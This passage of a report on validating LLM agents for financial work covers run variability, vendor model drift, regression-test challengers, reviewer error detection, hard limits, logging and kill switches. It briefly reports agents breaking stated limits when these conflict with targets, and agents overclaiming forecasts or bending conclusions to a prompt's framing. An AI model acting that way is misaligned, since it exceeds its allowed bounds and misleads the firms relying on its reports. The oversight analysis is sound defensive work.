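Agents can also reach the same decision by different paths. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases about compliance alerts and errors in financial data. On average, about 95% of the runs on a case gave the most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, meaning the same tool calls in the same order with the same inputs and results. The lowest possible share with three runs is 33%, so the paths varied a great deal.

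Some of these differences are harmless, such as a reworded explanation to a human colleague, but others change the evidence the agent finds. In three runs of one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes to a missing share identifier. The search in one run found nothing, while searches with slightly different wording in the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. The model passed the case to a person in all three runs, so comparing only the decisions would not have revealed this difference.

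The number of repeats also affects the result. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that if an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, it will give the same answer in all three of three runs 73% of the time, but in all eight of eight runs only 43% of the time. A firm should therefore use the same number of repeats when it compares two versions of an agent.

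### What changes after an update?

Firms that use a vendor's language model have to accept frequent changes. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that vendors retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and don't always publish a list of changes to the models they host.

A better average score can hide new errors. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, repeating each question 50 times. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three sets of questions. But on 5% to 8.3% of the questions in each set, the chance of a right answer reliably fell, by at least 20 percentage points.

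The next update, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the average score for following instructions by 3.9 points. When format was scored more leniently, the drop was only 0.04 points. A person might not notice a change in format, but a program that reads an agent's output could fail because of it. The questions weren't about finance, so the results may differ for a financial agent.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal, including the new model's confidence, that identified the answers most likely to get worse across every task and update. A firm may therefore not be able to rely on one signal to choose which answers to retest.

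*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change. The firm keeps a fixed set of requests, runs the old and new versions on it, and calculates the drift

D = share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes

where an outcome might be to answer, abstain or ask a person. If 15 of 300 outcomes differ, D is 5%, and staff inspect those 15. The measure misses a wrong figure if both versions answer. The pension fund could fix part of this by also recording the historical period each version chose. It should run the old version twice as well, because a drift of 5% means little if the old version disagrees with itself on 4% of requests.

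### Keeping control of a vendor's model

A firm can run these comparisons only if it knows when the model has changed. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for agents that allocate institutions' money, recommends fixing the model version for each review period and archiving the prompts, outputs and model name behind each decision. But vendors don't always offer a fixed version. Liu could use GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra only under undated names. OpenAI could therefore have changed the models during the study, so Liu reran the original tests alongside the later ones.

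Silent model changes are hard to prove. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, and treats this as a sign of a silent change. The trial was small, and ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure. A firm would have better evidence if it ran the same test requests every week, several times each.

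Running an open-weight model on its own computers gives a firm more control. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a model run locally with randomness turned off gave identical replies to identical prompts sent weeks apart more than 99.8% of the time. But local hosting alone doesn't ensure consistent conclusions. Liu's local model, Qwen3-32B, reached the same conclusion in all three runs on only 45% of the datasets without a signal and 15% of those with a 1% signal.

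*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its vendor releases a new version, until the agent passes validation again. The proposal allows no exceptions in the two highest risk tiers. This rule is reasonable for an agent whose estimates trigger trades, but it requires a fallback, such as an older VaR model that staff still know how to run.

### A simple test as challenger

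An agent's full memo has no obvious challenger model, but parts of it do. For example, Liu compared the agents with a standard regression test that checked each possible predictor for a relationship with returns, with a stricter threshold for evidence because there were several predictors.

In 110 of the simulated datasets, nothing predicted returns. In another 80, one variable explained 1% of the variation in returns. The agents first decided for themselves how much evidence was enough. In a second experiment, Liu told them to claim a successful forecast only if they could reject the hypothesis that there was no signal at the 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried.

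| | False claims, no rule | False claims, with rule | Real signals found, no rule | Real signals found, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Regression test | 8% | | 56% | |

The agents found more real signals than the test mainly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu made the test equally lenient, none of the three agents showed a clear advantage over it. The instruction greatly reduced false claims, but Sol and Terra then missed most of the real signals.

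A firm could instead let the agent propose a forecast and have ordinary software accept or reject it using later data that the agent hasn't seen. In Liu's exploratory trial, false claims stayed at 5% or less, and the software accepted 25% to 28% of forecasts when a real signal existed. That is better than the results for Sol and Terra under the instruction, but worse than those for Opus. The datasets contained at most one simple predictor, which favours the regression test, and an agent might do better on more complicated patterns.

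Another advantage of a fixed rule is that the wording of a request can't influence it. On another group of datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed a successful forecast 32% of the time when told in the prompt that success was very unlikely, and 61% of the time when told that earlier research had found a real signal. A portfolio manager who mentions a favourite theory in the request could easily get an analysis that supports it.

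### Can reviewers find the errors?

Other agents are a poor source of effective challenge. When Gao and Xiao had agents review one another's reports in writing, the spread of the estimates hardly changed. The spread shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because they imitated those reports.

There is little direct evidence on whether finance professionals catch errors in an agent's analysis. The closest experiment may be *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which tested 758 management consultants. In one task, consultants had to choose which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, and consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who didn't. The consultants were writing an analysis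 rather than formally reviewing one, and the model is now old. Still, the experiment shows that professionals can accept a plausible wrong answer that they would have avoided on their own.

Research on spreadsheets suggests that reviewers should work separately before they discuss a memo. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko asked 60 students to find eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% after meeting in groups of three. The groups found no new errors in their meetings but combined those that members had already found.

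Agents' remaining errors may be harder to find than those in Panko's spreadsheet. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, found that on difficult tasks agents still produced complete, well-structured workbooks, but the financial models in them were more often wrong. A tidy workbook is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is right. For the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of failed attempts came from misreading the task or poor professional judgement, and 13% from faults in building or delivering the model.

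A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in memos and counting how many they find. If 10% of an agent's memos contain a serious error and reviewers catch 63% of those memos, about 3.7% of all memos reach the client with a serious error. If that is too many, the firm needs a better agent, better reviewers or a less important use for the memos.

### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement

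An agent told to respect a limit may break it when the limit conflicts with a target, as most of the agents in EconSafeBench did. A hard limit enforced by ordinary software, such as the risk layer in Xue's trading system, applies whatever the agent decides.

Restricted permissions prevent an agent from taking actions its task doesn't require. An agent that writes memos needs to read holdings and prices, but it doesn't need a password that lets it place orders or edit the holdings database.

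An approval threshold sends selected cases to a person. When the agent gives advice, the fund's software could calculate VaR over several fixed periods and require approval if the results fall on both sides of the 10 million limit. The estimates of 8 and 13 million would trigger a review, even though the agent's own figure is well within the limit.

Khatchadourian compared fixed checks alone with two designs in which a second language model decides what to allow, using 1,080 runs of simulated banking tasks. Agents completed more tasks with fixed checks alone than with either of the other designs. Too many outcomes were missing for a firm conclusion, but the result gives no reason to prefer the more complicated designs.

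Logs help people find the cause of an error, though they don't prevent it. They should come from the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's account of its work. Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs and found that the damaged records still agreed with one another and passed a format check. Comparing them with a second record, made by the software that had carried out the calls, revealed the missing calls in all 48.

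Firms also need a way to stop an agent. Trading desks already have "kill switches", which Shen (2025) describes from industry experience in *GenAI on Wall Street*. A usable procedure states who may halt trading, who investigates, and who confirms that the repair works before trading resumes. Desks have often built these procedures separately, so a large firm may have dozens of different ones.

Switching off an agent that only gives advice doesn't withdraw the memos people have already read. The firm also needs a list of who received them and which decisions relied on them.

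None of these controls measures the quality of the advice. An agent that stays within its permissions can still wrongly recommend a 60/40 split. Hard limits reduce the damage from bad analysis, but the analysis still needs to be tested.

### Does validation cost more than the agent saves?

Validating an agent can easily take more time than the agent saves. Suppose an agent saves five hours on each of 200 memos a year, or 1,000 hours in total. Writing 299 test cases at two hours each takes about 600 hours. Checking the agent's answers at half an hour each takes about 150 hours per round, and the firm needs four rounds a year if the vendor updates the model every quarter. Validation then takes about 1,200 hours in the first year.

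The usual reply is that the effort should match the consequences of an error. For background notes, the firm might accept evidence that the error rate is below 5%, which would require 59 cases and about 240 hours of work. For a program that can sell 23 million of assets, the full 1,200 hours could be worthwhile. At 80 an hour, that work costs 96,000, which the firm recovers if it reduces the yearly chance of a 5 million loss by two percentage points.

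These figures are invented, and published data on the real costs are hard to find. The reply is still persuasive, with two qualifications. First, the firm has to track how people use the output, since that determines the consequences. Second, some uses have consequences too serious for light testing and savings too small to pay for thorough testing, so it is sensible to do without the agent in those cases.

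### Validating the pension fund's agent

The validator starts with the inventory and finds two uses: memos for the investment committee and the nightly VaR, which can trigger sales. The VaR use needs stricter evidence, so the validator considers it separately.

For the memos, the firm first defines what counts as a serious error, such as one that changes the recommendation or moves VaR by more than 10%. It then fixes the historical periods, requires the agent to include the pension obligations, and adds an assumptions register and a reverse stress test. The validator runs 299 varied requests with known answers, including some that set the unreachable return target of 6.5%, and reads a sample of the traces. Finally, committee members review memos with planted errors.

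| Evidence | Approval | Conditional approval | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 requests with known answers | No serious errors | Errors only in one kind of request, which the firm can exclude before retesting | Serious errors across several kinds |
| Historical periods | Every memo shows VaR for each required period | The agent sometimes leaves one out, and software blocks the memo | The choice of period is visible only in the trace |
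| Unreachable return target | The agent reports that the target conflicts with the cap | It recommends a breach, and software stops the memo | The breach reaches the committee without a warning |
| Planted errors | Reviewers find nearly all of them | They find enough only with a second reviewer | They miss many even with a second reviewer |
| Model updates | The firm controls the version | The vendor gives enough notice for a retest | The vendor can change the model without the firm detecting it |

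The agent that wrote the original memo would fail because it left out the obligations and showed its choice of period only in the trace. With the periods fixed and the obligations included, it could receive conditional approval for drafting memos, as long as an analyst checks each one and software blocks incomplete ones.

The decision is simpler for the nightly VaR. The validator should reject the agent here, because the fund would gain almost nothing from the agent's flexibility. An ordinary program can calculate VaR by a fixed method, and the firm can backtest that program over 250 days.
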